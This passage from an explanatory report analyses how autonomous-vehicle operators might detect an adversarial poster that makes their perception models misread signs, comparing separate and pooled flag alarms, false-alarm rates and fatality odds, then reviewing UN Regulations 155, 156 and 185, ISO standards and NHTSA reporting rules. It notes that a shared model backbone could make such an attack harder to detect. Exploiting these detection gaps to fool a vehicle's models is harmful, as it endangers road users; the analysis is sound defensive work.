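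The formula doesn't include traffic, so the average number of cars fooled before an alarm is the same on busy and quiet roads. A busy road might reach 30 misreadings in an hour, while a quiet one might take a month. The number varies a lot from case to case, and there is an 11% chance that 50 misreadings will pass without an alarm.

Suppose the poster fools the cars of five operators. If each operator waits for three flags of its own, their cars misread the poster about 150 times in total. If the operators pool their flags, the alarm comes after about 30 misreadings, or six per operator.

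| Share of misreadings flagged | One operator | Five operators, separate alarms | Five operators, pooled flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 30 | 6 |
| 10% | 30 | 150 | 30 |
| 1% | 300 | 1,500 | 300 |

Raising the flag rate from 10% to 50% helps the five operators as much as pooling does. At a flag rate of 1%, even pooled flags come too late to protect hundreds of cars.

The assumption that flags are independent is doubtful. If a pattern makes a model confidently wrong in one car, it will probably do the same in others with that model, and the fleet's flag rate could be close to zero. Operators with different models then gain more from pooling flags. Suppose four operators' cars never flag the poster, while the fifth's flag one misreading in ten. Working alone, the four would never get an alarm. With pooled flags and equal traffic, all five would get one after about 150 misreadings. A backbone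 shared by all five could remove this advantage, so it might make an attack harder to detect as well as easier to reuse.

Pooling also collects more ordinary errors. Suppose these errors give each operator an average of 0.1 flags a week, arriving at random, at each of 10,000 places, and that three flags at the same place within a week raise an alarm. The five operators would have about eight false alarms a week in total if they worked separately, but about 144 if they pooled their flags and kept the same threshold. Raising the pooled threshold to five flags would reduce false alarms to about two a week. On a busy road, the alarm for the poster would then come after about 50 misreadings, still only a third as many as with separate alarms. The one-week limit makes traffic matter again, because flags on a quiet road may come too far apart to raise an alarm.

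### When the first misreading can kill

Thirty misreadings may be tolerable if each one only makes a car drive slightly too slowly for a few seconds. If each has a chance $h$ of killing someone, the chance of at least one death in $n$ misreadings is

$$1-(1-h)^n$$

If $h$ is one in 1,000, this is 3% for 30 misreadings and 14% for 150, so pooling makes a large difference. If $h$ is one in ten, it is 96% even for 30.

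If the first misreading causes a fatal crash, the flag threshold no longer matters, because the operator will investigate without waiting for two more flags. A quick warning to the other operators could still prevent up to four more fatal crashes, one for each company that would otherwise have to learn from its own. But monitoring cannot prevent the first death. That requires a vehicle in which one misreading is unlikely to be fatal, for example because a separate system can brake for a pedestrian.

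### What the rules require

The main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) from UNECE, the United Nations body that sets vehicle regulations. To get a new type of vehicle approved in countries that apply it, a manufacturer must show that it monitors its vehicles on the road for cyber-attacks, can analyze their logs, and responds to threats "within a reasonable timeframe". The regulation does not specify a number of days.

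The regulation arguably covers a poster, but its wording leaves room for dispute. It defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and a poster doesn't break into any component. But a camera is an electronic component, and the regulation defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may result in harm. Manufacturers must also consider relevant threats beyond those the regulation lists. Excluding posters fits the word "cyber" better, while including them fits the regulation's purpose of keeping vehicles safe from attackers.

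The monitoring provisions do not require a manufacturer to warn its competitors. National approval authorities must tell one another how they assess manufacturers, but this requirement does not cover news of attacks. The provisions apply only indirectly to the supplier of a backbone. Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval, according to the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, and they must manage the risks that suppliers introduce, for example through contracts. A carmaker that downloads a public encoder may have no such contract with the encoder's publisher.

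UN Regulation No. 156 covers how manufacturers manage software updates, so it applies to the update that corrects a misreading, whatever caused it, but not to detecting an attack.

The industry standard ISO/SAE 21434 deals with cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, and it raises much the same question as Regulation 155 about whether a poster is covered. Regulation 155 names the standard in a footnote as an example of what an authority's experts should know. Another industry standard, ISO/PAS 8800, deals with the safety of AI in road vehicles. A misread sign fits that subject more naturally because it is a safety problem with or without an attacker. Neither standard can require a carmaker to warn a competitor unless a law or contract makes the standard binding.

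A newer UN regulation may come closer to covering the whole problem. Governments adopted it in June 2026 for automated driving systems, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as number 185, covering cars, buses and trucks among other vehicles. ERTICO (2026), a European partnership for transport technology, said it would enter into force in late July. Manufacturers must monitor their systems' performance continuously and report on it, according to UN News (2026). Because this duty is based on how well vehicles drive, it should cover misreadings caused by a poster, even if nobody has identified the poster as an attack. The reports may still not reach other operators in time to help them.

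In the United States, companies report safety defects to NHTSA under a federal rule, 49 CFR Part 573. A car that drives through red lights because of a poster could count as defective even though nobody tampered with its software. But someone first has to decide that the weakness is a defect. In the school-bus case, Waymo decided on a recall two weeks after it finished updating its cars.

A duty to report crashes, such as the one NHTSA imposed in 2021, would not cover a misreading that doesn't cause a crash. Waymo, for example, reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, and NHTSA (2025) opened its investigation after finding a media report about one car in Atlanta. The NTSB's separate investigation will take longer, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

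Recall reports are public, so competitors can learn from them, but slowly. Waymo filed its report on flooded roads 16 days after the first known event, its report on school buses after 79 days, and its report on construction zones after 82 days. A poster that fooled several fleets could do most of its harm before such a report was filed.

Operators could warn one another much sooner without revealing how their software works. The pooled alarm in the example needs only the place, time and kind of mistake, not images or model details. Operators may still find it hard to agree to share this, because the flags would reveal a company's possible errors, and none of the seven companies that Markey's office questioned would disclose how often its cars need help.
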